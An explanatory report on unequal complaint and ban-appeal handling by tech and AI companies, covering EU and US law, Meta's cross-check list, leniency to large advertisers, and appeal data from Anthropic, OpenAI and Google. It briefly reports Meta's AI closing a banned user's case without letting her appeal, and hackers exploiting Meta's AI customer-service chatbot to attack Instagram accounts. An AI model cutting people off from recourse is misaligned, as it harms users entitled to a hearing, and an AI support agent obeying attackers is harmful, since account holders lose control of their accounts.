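If people value courtesy and a hearing for their own sake, an institution can use both to get them to accept unfair decisions. MacCoun warns that this leaves people open to manipulation and exploitation. *The limits of procedural justice* contains a similar criticism, that police reform may distract from more urgent questions about when officers should use their powers at all. Similarly, a developer could put great effort into wording its ban notices and little into checking whether the bans are right.

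Courtesy does not always placate people, though. In one experiment that MacCoun describes, people who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence thought a conviction unfair even when the trial was fair. A user who knows she broke no rule will probably be just as hard to placate. The danger that courtesy will placate a wronged user is greater when the rule is vague or the company withholds its evidence, because the user then cannot tell whether the decision was wrong.

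Much of the research cannot reveal this kind of manipulation because it measures people's opinions of procedures, and people can misjudge how fair a procedure is. Tyler and Mentovich, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, define procedural justice as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures.

The wording of a survey question also affects what it measures. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure was fair. A company that asks "Do you trust us to handle complaints well?" will therefore learn more about whether people think its procedure is fair than about whether they think its decisions are.

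A simple calculation shows how courtesy can conceal a status gap. Suppose a company wrongly bans 100 well-known users and 100 ordinary ones, then restores 80 of the first group and 50 of the second. In both groups, 90% of the people who get their accounts back are satisfied, as are 60% of those who receive a polite refusal. Overall satisfaction will be 84% among well-known users and 75% among ordinary ones:

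Satisfaction gap = outcome gap × (satisfaction after success − satisfaction after refusal) = 30 points × (0.9 − 0.6) = 9 points

If the refusals were rude and satisfied only 20% of recipients, the satisfaction gap would be 21 points. Polite refusals therefore cut the visible gap by more than half, even though they restore no accounts. If the company wrote especially kind refusals to ordinary users, and 78% of them were satisfied, the survey would show no gap.

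Expectations can also distort the comparison, since people judge a procedure partly by what they expected. A celebrity used to immediate attention may resent waiting a day, while an ordinary customer who expected no answer may be pleased to get one after a week. The customer could score the procedure as high as the celebrity does, or higher, although she waited seven times as long. Neither normally knows how the company treated the other.

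Surveys also miss many of the people a channel serves worst. Response rates in Queensland and Scotland were low even though every driver surveyed had met an officer and received a questionnaire. If a company sends its survey when it closes a case, the survey won't reach complainants whose cases it has not opened.

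## What the law requires of complaint handling

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full to online services since February 2024, requires online platforms to handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner" (Council of the European Union, 2022). The word "non-discriminatory" is probably the closest EU law comes to banning a status gap. How far the requirement protects an ordinary chatbot user depends on what that word means and whether the chatbot counts as a platform.

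### Reasons, complaints and outside review

Article 17 applies before anyone complains. It requires a company that hosts users' content to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes that content or closes an account. The company must set out the facts it relied on, any use of automation in the decision, and how the user can challenge the decision. This reduces the advantage of knowing someone on the staff, because every banned user should learn enough to write a proper appeal. But the duty covers only penalties for content that is illegal or breaks the company's terms, so someone who loses an account over a disputed payment may get no explanation.

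Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain about a platform's decision, and complaining is free. People who reported someone else's content can also complain if the platform refused to act. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise how it decides them.

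The article does not define "non-discriminatory". On a narrow reading, the word covers only traits that discrimination law usually protects, such as race and sex, and a platform could lawfully answer celebrities first. A broader reading seems more plausible. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which companies must take into account when they enforce their terms, has an open-ended list of forbidden grounds that includes property and social origin. A platform would also struggle to call its process "non-arbitrary" if it moved a complaint up the queue because of the sender's follower count. Still, fame is neither property nor social origin, so a court would have to extend the list to cover it.

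The rule on staff may also allow unequal treatment, because it requires supervision but does not clearly require a person to read each complaint. A platform could have a person review every appeal from well-known users and let software decide the rest, with qualified staff checking samples. That might satisfy the rule on automation, but the platform would still have to explain why it reviewed the two groups' appeals differently.

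Platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally under Article 20 in the DSA's first two years, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). This figure combines all complainants, so it does not reveal whether prominent users won more often. Compliance is uneven. The accounting firm KPMG compared the independent audits that the largest services must undergo and found that the rules on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, especially those on complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse.

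Users who distrust the platform's own review can take their complaint to an outside body under Article 21. They choose from bodies that a national regulator has certified as independent, and pay nothing or a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. This gives someone with no contacts at the company a second review, but the platform does not have to accept the result.

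The outside reviewer also needs the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of disputes over account suspensions, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs for an independent review. Outside review may not help users much when they cannot see what triggered a ban, because the reviewer often cannot see it either.

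Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", provided the notices concern the flagger's area of expertise. National regulators award this status to organisations that show they have expertise, are independent of platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on their notices, and a regulator can suspend or revoke the status of a flagger whose notices are often wrong.

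This priority comes with a role that any qualified organisation can apply for, and fame does not qualify a celebrity for it. It covers only reports about illegal content, so a trusted flagger gets no advantage when appealing against the closure of its own account. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), published in May, include advice on the technical and organisational measures platforms need to provide this priority.

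### Which AI services the DSA covers

The DSA sorts services by what they do, and a single AI product can include several kinds of service. Articles 20 to 22 apply to online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. Article 17 applies more widely, to any hosting service. The table classifies common features of AI products this way, though only a regulator or court can settle doubtful cases.

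| Feature | Likely category | Reasons for a penalty (Article 17) | Complaints, outside bodies and trusted flaggers (Articles 20–22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public catalogue of chatbots made by users | Online platform | Yes | Yes |
| Public discussion forum | Online platform | Yes | Yes |
| Web search inside a chatbot | Search engine | Only if it also counts as hosting | No |
| Private conversation with a chatbot | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably not |

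Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 to 22 unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large.

On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the Commission has designated as a very large online search engine (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million average monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 30, 2026. Anthropic calculated that its services were well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

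The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so from January 2027 its provider must assess risks, undergo audits and share data with researchers. The designation does not by itself give ChatGPT users the complaint rights in Articles 20 to 22, because those rights belong to users of platforms.

The chat function remains the hardest part of ChatGPT to classify. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which rested on the app's social network and not its messaging service. They think OpenAI may still have to cover the chat function in its risk assessment, as a system related to search. But a company can assess the risk of unfair bans without giving banned users a right to a hearing.

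Some weaker duties apply to every service the DSA covers, including search engines. Article 14 requires companies to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". Article 12 requires them to provide a contact point where users can choose a means of communication that does "not solely rely on automated tools".

OpenAI's contact points for EU users are an AI chat interface and the telephone line that an AI system answers. Anthropic's is its support chat. Both companies let at least some customers reach a person from there, so having an AI agent answer first does not necessarily break the rule. It is less clear whether Anthropic's policy for free users complies, since they get human help only for deleting an account. Article 12 makes no exception for people who do not pay. If Anthropic applies the same policy to EU users of features that the DSA covers, it may be giving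 some of them less than the law requires.

### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act, a separate law on the safety of AI systems, gives individuals two rights. One, in Article 85, has applied since August 2, 2026, and lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy. It also covers only breaches of the Act, and a wrongful ban from a chatbot usually does not breach it.

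Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and credit scoring, so a job applicant rejected with the help of such a system could ask what part it played. Closing a chatbot account is not on the list. This right was also due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the main rules for the listed systems until December 2, 2027, so the right may have little practical effect until then.

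The Act's rules on serious incidents, such as deaths and grave harm to health, place duties on companies. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report these incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither article gives the injured person a way to file a report. That person can complain under Article 85 if there was a breach, or tell the company, which may not read the message. If a developer reads complaints from prominent users first, the authorities will probably learn about incidents that harmed those users sooner than incidents that harmed others.

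California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents". A person doesn't need to go through a company's support desk or be a customer to use it.

But the office must review reports from developers, whereas it "may review" those from the public. Developers' better evidence about their own models partly justifies this preference, but the justification is weakest when a developer has missed or concealed a problem. The definition of a critical safety incident also excludes most of what ordinary users complain about, including bans, billing errors and false statements about a person. It covers events such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a model.

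### One deadline for every complainant

The Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly uses flexible terms for response times, such as "timely" and "without undue delay". Its explanatory recitals state that some kinds of illegal content take longer to assess than others, and mention 24 hours only as a benchmark for valid reports of illegal hate speech. This flexibility makes sense when cases differ, but it makes it hard to show that a company answered someone too late.

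In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and obtained harmful answers from ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They reported the 20 worst through the form OpenAI directs EU users to. Two weeks later they had received one reply, which did not identify the report it answered, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

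Article 16 of the DSA requires hosting services to confirm receipt of notices of illegal content and communicate a decision without undue delay. It is unclear whether the article covers a chatbot's private answers, or whether the reported answers were illegal. All 20 reports came from one account, and no well-known person sent the same complaints for comparison. The test therefore shows that OpenAI replied to few reports, but not whether it would have replied to a celebrity's.

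Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that mainly host user content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement that the person did not consent. These requirements are the same whether or not the person is famous. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't comply.

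A deadline like this limits the status gap without eliminating it. If a platform removes images of actors within an hour and images of everyone else after 47 hours, it meets the deadline each time, but ordinary victims wait almost two days longer. The 48 hours begin only when a valid request arrives, so staff can also help a well-known person fix a defective request while leaving others to work out what is missing. Because the law applies to sites that publish users' content, it may not cover an AI tool that generates such an image privately.

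The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the deadline has worked in its first six months, and even harder to tell whether platforms have met it equally for everyone.

### What companies have to publish

None of these laws requires a company to publish response times or outcomes broken down by the complainant's fame, wealth or value as a customer. The closest requirement in SB 53 is an annual summary of incidents, starting in 2027, in which the information is anonymised and combined.

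The DSA goes furthest, requiring companies to report how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the spreadsheet they must use, which sorts complaints by the decision in dispute, such as a removed post or a closed account. Trusted flaggers are the only senders it separates from the rest. Companies must report the median time they take to act on trusted flaggers' notices alongside the median for all notices, and the number of complaints about their refusals to act on trusted flaggers' notices. Regulators can therefore check whether trusted flaggers get the priority the law requires, but they cannot use the spreadsheet to detect preferences for other senders that the law may forbid.

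An overall median can hide a large gap in waiting times between well-known users and everyone else. If a company receives 1,000 appeals, answers the 50 from well-known users within an hour and takes 300 hours over each of the other 950, the median is 300 hours, the same as if everyone had waited that long. Companies may add further breakdowns, but the template does not require them.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalogue of user-made GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but does not say which. The complaint figures are in the accompanying spreadsheets. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that it generally lets people appeal when it terminates their accounts and that a human agent reviews those appeals, but it did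 not describe how it decides the order in which they are reviewed.

Some of the response times for notices can also be misleading. According to the cover letter, OpenAI calculates the figure for a broad category of content by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. If two subcategories with 10 reports each had medians of one and two hours, and a third with 10,000 reports had a median of 200 hours, the category would show two hours, even though nearly all its reports were in the subcategory with the 200-hour median.

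Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers within the DSA's scope. Its overview describes automated detection, action against accounts and the blocking of web addresses in search, but gives no complaint figures, which again belong in a separate spreadsheet. Anthropic warns that the Commission's format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai. Anthropic also does not break down its worldwide totals by type of user. Those totals include 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

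From January 2027, regulators will be able to demand the data behind OpenAI's published totals. The DSA's recitals mention data on internal complaint-handling systems as something regulators may demand from a very large service. Vetted researchers will also be able to request data, but only to study what the DSA calls "systemic risks", so they would first have to argue that unequal complaint handling contributes to such a risk, for example discrimination. To measure a status gap, either group would need the arrival time, answer time and outcome of each complaint, linked to an indicator of the sender's status. If OpenAI does not keep those records together, its complaint data alone will not be enough.

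## Meta's cross-check program and its list of protected accounts

Meta's cross-check program guarantees listed accounts extra human review before the company removes their posts, whereas most users lose the post first and appeal afterwards. It is the best publicly documented case of a company building status into its review system. The evidence comes from leaked documents and an outside inquiry, not from compulsory reporting.

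### How the list became public

Meta began the program in 2013, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Staff compiled lists of users whose posts they thought would be especially risky to remove by mistake, based on type of user, number of followers and subject matter. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account. By October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages.

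The Oversight Board learned of cross-check only in 2021, while deciding whether Meta had been right to suspend Donald Trump. Meta had left the program out of its first submission and described it only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had received different treatment. That September, the Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The Journal reported that listed users could avoid a penalty by editing or deleting a post that broke the rules within 24 hours. Platformer quotes an internal review from 2019 that called the favouritism widespread and "not publicly defensible".

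Meta then asked the Board for advice. The inquiry took more than a year, partly because Meta took months to answer some questions. Meta answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions fully and 11 partly, and left five unanswered. It refused to give the Board the list, citing users' privacy. After almost five months it supplied a version without names, which included little more than each account's type, country and language, and whether Meta considered it "civic" or a business partner. A quarter of the Instagram accounts had no country or language listed and belonged to neither group, so the Board could not tell why Meta protected them. The Board's opinion, published in December 2022, therefore describes the procedure in detail but contains much less about who benefited.

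### What happens to a flagged post

When Meta briefed the Board, it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even if 99% of them were correct, it would make a million mistakes a day. For most users, when software or a reviewer identifies a violation, Meta removes the post or covers it with a warning, and it may also penalize the account.

If the author is on the list, the post stays up and people can keep sharing it. It can go through five reviews, counting the one that flagged it:

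1. Software or a human reviewer flags the post.
2. A regional team that knows the language and the local context checks it.
3. The Early Response Team, a specialist group, checks it again. This is the first team that can order its removal.
4. In difficult cases, that team consults policy experts and the company's legal, communications and public policy staff.
5. On rare occasions, senior executives decide.

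The Early Response Team can apply rules that ordinary reviewers cannot, including exceptions for newsworthy posts and for posts that break the letter of a rule but not its purpose. At the time of the opinion, its members did not need to know the language of a post and relied on translations and notes from the regional team.

Meta removes the post only if every reviewer in turn finds a violation. Any one reviewer can clear it and end the process, so an extra review can never hurt the author, and mistakes in the author's favour accumulate. If each reviewer wrongly cleared 10% of the posts that broke the rules, 10% of those posts would stay up after one further review, 19% after two and 34% after four (1 − 0.9⁴). The true increase would be smaller because real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same posts.

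In 2021, Meta added a second route to cross-check review that selected flagged posts by their content, and by early 2022 this route covered all users. An algorithm queued posts for regional teams or contractors when a penalty was likely to be a serious mistake. The regional teams had to review posts from listed accounts first. If nobody reached a post in the content-based queue within two to four days, it "timed out" and Meta applied the original penalty without another review.

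| | Ordinary post | Post chosen by the algorithm | Post from a listed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first flag | Meta removes it | It stays up | It stays up |
| Further human review before removal | None | Only if staff have time | Guaranteed |
| Review with full discretion before removal | None | Rare | Guaranteed |
| If no reviewer gets to it | The removal stands | Meta removes it after two to four days | It stays up |

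Through cross-check, 0.01% of marked content reached reviewers with full discretion, which would have been roughly 10,000 posts a day at the time of the briefings. Meta had repeatedly told the public that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading because so few posts reached anyone who could apply all of those policies.

Some accounts had a stronger exemption, which Meta calls a "technical correction". It automatically stops Meta from enforcing a particular rule against an account, and Meta was applying about a thousand of these a day. It is typically used to protect a reputable publisher whose frequent posting sets off the spam filter. Meta admitted that different teams had in the past given the same account several exemptions, which together gave it unplanned protection from a wide range of penalties.

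### Delays and overturn rates

Meta aimed for the regional team to review a listed account's post within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. But a final decision took more than five days on average, with averages of about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait was 222 days. Meta's graphs of these delays cover March 2021 to February 2022.

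The overall average was probably well above five days. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts in this queue. If 40% of all the posts came from the United States and took 12 days each, they alone would contribute 4.8 days to the average. However, the figures may describe different periods.

Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up. Removing a harmful post after 12 days therefore does little for the people it has harmed.

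Meta judged the program by its overturn rate, meaning the share of flagged posts that reviewers cleared. For listed accounts, the rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. For the content-based queue, it was about 80% in February 2022 and 70% from March to May.

Meta gave listed accounts the same guarantee whether the overturn rate was 30% or 90%, although the program's effect differs greatly between the two. If 1,000 posts from listed accounts are flagged and 90% of the flags are overturned, the delay protects 900 acceptable posts and leaves 100 bad ones online for days. At 30%, it protects 300 acceptable posts and leaves 700 bad ones online.

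Even this calculation assumes that the final decisions were right. Reviewers of listed accounts could use exceptions unavailable to whoever flagged the post, and they may have worried about offending an important user. Either would raise the overturn rate, but only the exceptions could make the decisions more accurate. To separate the two effects, reviewers who cannot see the account would have to judge the same posts again.

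The rates of 70% to 80% for the content-based queue suggest that many of the posts that timed out were acceptable. If those posts resembled the ones that staff reviewed, Meta wrongly removed 700 to 800 of every 1,000. The real share may be lower, since staff probably reviewed the highest-ranked posts first. The rates can't be applied to all of Meta's removals, because the algorithm selects likely mistakes.

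The two sets of rates also suggest that Meta prioritized the wrong review queue by its own measure of success. It sent reviewers to the queue for listed accounts first, but when the overturn rate for those accounts was near 30%, an hour spent on the content-based queue would probably have prevented more than twice as many mistakes.

### Who got on the list

Meta's categories of protected accounts included government bodies, media organisations, businesses, creators and users whom it had often penalised by mistake. The Board found that Meta also considered the seniority of the executives who would have to sort out an error. The "extremely high severity" tag corresponded to a risk that a case would reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. The list was thus partly meant to avoid provoking people who could contact executives directly or cause a public controversy.

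This criterion gave formal protection, before any mistake happened, to people who could already have gotten one corrected informally with a phone call. People without such contacts had to rely on the ordinary appeal.

Meta also chose which businesses to list partly by how much they spent or earned across its apps. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts. Meta's average revenue per person there was about three times that in Europe and 12 times that in the Asia-Pacific region. The Board saw this as a sign of the financial incentives behind the program. The two countries also accounted for 42% of the reviewed posts, but this is weaker evidence because Meta's software may detect more violations in English.

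The delay can harm people other than the account holder, as in the case of the footballer Neymar. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had posted intimate images of another person on Facebook and Instagram without that person's consent. The video was online for more than a day, and an internal review counted 56 million views, according to a Guardian report that the Board cites. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. The Board found it difficult to understand why such a post, from an account with more than 100 million followers, would not have gone to the front of the queue if Meta had any system of prioritization.

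A backlog might explain the delay but not the lighter penalty. Meta eventually told the Board that it had only removed Neymar's content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account. Meta later announced a deal under which Neymar would stream games exclusively on Facebook. The Board notes the deal but does not claim that it influenced the penalty. It is also unclear how often listed users received lighter punishments, because Meta said it had no statistically significant data comparing their penalties with other people's.

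### Meta's defence and its answers to the Board

Meta argues that some mistakes do much more damage than others. It points to journalists in war zones, people who repost abuse to condemn it, and photographs of breast reconstruction that its software mistakes for pornography. Wrongly removing a page with a large following also affects the followers. Meta says cross-check helps reviewers apply the same standards more accurately and exempts nobody from them.

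The Board agreed that extra review can be a useful safeguard. Meta's best examples justify protecting war reporters and patients, but its list also includes "advertisers of high value", whom it protects partly for revenue. Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of harmful posts, because of "the perception of censorship". That is a concern about the company's reputation, though wrongful removals also harm users.

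The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta said it would implement 11 fully and 15 in part, refused five, and promised to assess whether one was feasible. The table lists some of the most important recommendations.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Act on severe violations before the extra review ends | Accepted | It already removed some extremely severe content at once |
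| Stop running the program with a backlog | Accepted | It would consider letting listed accounts' posts time out too when volumes surged |
| Separate human-rights listings from business ones | Accepted in part | The two overlap |
| Publish clear criteria for the list | Accepted in part | Detailed criteria would help people manipulate the system |
| Require more than one employee to approve a listing | Accepted in part | It preferred audits, because extra approvers would take staff from urgent cases |
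| Remove accounts that repeatedly break the rules | Accepted in part | Violations would bring forward an audit but were not enough on their own |
| Let users apply for a place | Refused | Bad actors could exploit the process |
| Mark officials', businesses' and media accounts as listed | Refused | Attackers could target them |
| Publish how many views harmful posts gain during review | Refused | It already reported the prevalence of harmful content overall |

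Some of the labels overstated Meta's commitments. Meta classed access for outside researchers as "implementing fully", but committed only to evaluating possible solutions. It partly accepted the advice not to put listed accounts automatically ahead of the content-based queue, but its commitment was to explore letting more reviewers apply all the rules, which would not change whose posts they read first.

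The security argument against marking accounts has some merit, because a hijacker would value an account whose posts stay up after software flags them. The Board acknowledged this risk but thought stronger account protection could contain it. The argument does not apply to publishing the total number of views that harmful posts gain while they await review, since that figure would not identify anyone. Without it, outsiders cannot calculate how much the program harms other users.

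Meta has since made some of the promised changes. The Oversight Board reported that the company had cleared the backlogs for listed accounts and cut its enforcement exemption list by more than half. Only a designated group of employees can now add accounts. Meta audits most listings every year but reviews some former officials and other public figures only every three years. Users can ask to be left off the list, but Meta will not confirm whether they were ever on it.

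Meta's published description of cross-check, last updated in November 2024, still refers to the list. Meta renamed the list-based review "Sensitive Entity Secondary Review" that year. The description still includes high-value advertisers among the eligible accounts, and the only count it gives is from October 2021.

Meta has more recently invested in a system that depends less on identity. According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to cover more users. One result was more money for Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers until a majority agrees. The number of reviews depends on factors such as the post's views and potential for harm.

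A majority vote also avoids the bias in the author's favour. If each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a harmful post, the chance that at least two of three would do so is 2.8%, compared with 34% for at least one of four. Extra review can make decisions more accurate without favouring the author, provided that one reviewer cannot clear a post alone.

### Leniency toward large advertisers

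Internal documents that Reuters obtained show a similar preference in Meta's advertising business. According to articles in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a 2024 document stated that Meta would block a small advertiser only after it was flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Other documents showed that some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

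Comparing these numbers overstates the difference if large advertisers run far more advertisements. For example, eight strikes in 100 advertisements is a rate of 8%, while 500 in 50,000 is 1%. A fair comparison would need the number of advertisements behind each count and the same definition of a strike.

The documents on China provide better evidence of motive. In May 2025, Meta's staff found that 800 advertising accounts had generated $28 million in a month from advertisements that broke its rules. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts that had special protection because they belonged to Meta's partner agencies. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large partners that controlled the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million, a tenth of the total.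 Meta told Reuters that the figures were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

The partners' protection worked much like cross-check. An advertisement from one of Meta's top Chinese agencies kept running after software flagged it until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Meta kept earning money from the advertisement in the meantime, so it had less reason to hurry.

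People who reported fraud fared much worse. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Meta aimed to reduce that to 75%. In 2022, it had told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, since these scams could upset public figures and advertisers.

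A recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force lost her Facebook account to hackers, who used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. She estimates that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports. Before the company took the account offline, a former army officer who trusted her had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had also lost money. The documents give no comparable figure for reports from celebrities, so they show very poor service and a stated priority, but not how much service differed by status.

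Meta said the documents "present a selective view" of its work against fraud, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

### Users who reach only AI

Constantin reports that Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would play a larger part in identifying accounts that violate its rules and in deciding appeals. Later that year, the company cut thousands of jobs, some of them held by people who had done this work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company as starting to deploy more advanced AI systems after testing them for content enforcement.

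Meta permanently disabled Jasmine Ault's Facebook and Instagram accounts, which held 20 years of personal data and contacts. She could reach only AI chatbots, and Meta's AI closed her case without letting her appeal, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* (2026). Athenia Rodney was accused of posting child exploitation material and recovered her accounts only after the New York Times intervened.

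Cross-check also covers the removal of whole pages and profiles, so a listed business should receive a human review before Meta deletes its account. Meta does not disclose who is listed. Camille Hanson, the language teacher, had nearly a million followers and her appeal was rejected, which suggests that a following of that size does not guarantee a place on the list.

Constantin quotes Meta's spokesman as saying that the new tools find 10% more violations than human moderators do and get 13% fewer decisions wrong. Meta also says that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about, so those accounts are poor evidence against the new tools' first decisions. But a 13% reduction still leaves 87 mistakes for every 100 that human moderators would have made, and the figure does not measure how well AI corrects mistakes on appeal.

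Automated appeals could reduce favouritism within the official appeals process if the software ignores who is complaining. They also make contacts outside that process more valuable, because a journalist or an acquaintance at Meta may be the only way to reach a person. Automation also creates security risks, as in May 2026, when hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

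The Oversight Board first reviewed the disabling of an account in a decision published in June 2026. It upheld a permanent ban on a user who had made severe threats against a journalist, but raised concerns about due process (*Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*). Meta disables some accounts after a series of strikes and others immediately. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, the Board criticises this system as opaque and inconsistent.

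MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports concerns about a lack of human oversight, even in appeals over longstanding and widely followed accounts. The CSR Journal's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Company for Lack of Transparency* reports that subscribers to Meta Verified, who pay for direct access to customer service, also often struggle to get help with a ban. The sharpest division at Meta may now be between a small group with listed accounts or useful contacts and everyone else, including many popular and paying users.

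The Board recommended a dashboard where users could see their violations, AI's role in moderating their posts, and how to appeal. It also wanted appeals to let people explain themselves in writing. Meta said it would review the recommendations. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

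## Appeals against account bans at AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually close accounts before hearing objections, as Meta does with most of its users. No internal documents like those about Meta's cross-check program have become public, so the evidence consists of the companies' instructions for appealing, Anthropic's half-yearly totals of bans and appeals, and what banned users have posted online.

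### How each company handles a ban

Anthropic looks for misuse with classifiers, which are versions of Claude instructed or trained to recognise particular violations. It may ban people for repeatedly breaking its usage policy, opening an account in an unsupported location or breaching its terms of service. Anthropic says banned customers on the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans all have the same options. They can appeal, delete the account or export their data, though Anthropic restricts exports after some violations.

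OpenAI tells users to check its notice for the reason and next steps. For some violations, it warns people first and closes the account only if the problem continues. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision on appeal. It adds that the company may act against people who misuse the complaints process. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) states that the company aims to finish reviewing UK appeals within 10 business days, though complex cases may take longer.

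Google's best-documented bans involve Antigravity, its AI programming tool. In February 2026, Google cut off users who had connected their Antigravity accounts to outside tools such as OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on models from various companies. The error message quoted in *Gemini Code Assist API 403 Error* cites a breach of the terms of service and directs users to Google Cloud Support or a feedback email address. Google later added an appeal form. One paying customer complained in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* that the form had only a checkbox, with no space to explain what had happened. Another user wrote in *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) that Google had promised to restore the account within 24 to 72 hours, but that it was still closed after 90 hours.

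| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Antigravity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Screen at login | Email with an appeal link | Error message |
| How to appeal | Form behind the login | Link in the email, or a public form | Form, feedback address or Cloud Support |
| Reviewer | Safeguards team | A "specialized team", according to forum staff | Unclear |
| Specific reason | Not promised | Should be in the notice, but some users report a generic one | Users report only a reference to the terms |
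| Second appeal | Not mentioned | None after a final decision, according to forum staff | Unclear |
| Differences by plan | Same form for all individual plans, separate button for paused organisations | None stated | Unclear |

A checkbox gives the user almost no process control, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's forms at least allow an explanation.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal counts

Anthropic has published four half-yearly sets of figures, in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns are calculated from its rounded counts.

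| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

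In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The overturn rate therefore more than tripled, but Anthropic does not explain why. Its software may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or more of the people with good cases may have appealed. A change in how Anthropic describes the grounds for a ban is unlikely to explain the increase by itself. The company had added its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, but the wider description already accompanied the figures for late 2025, when the overturn rate was 3.3%.

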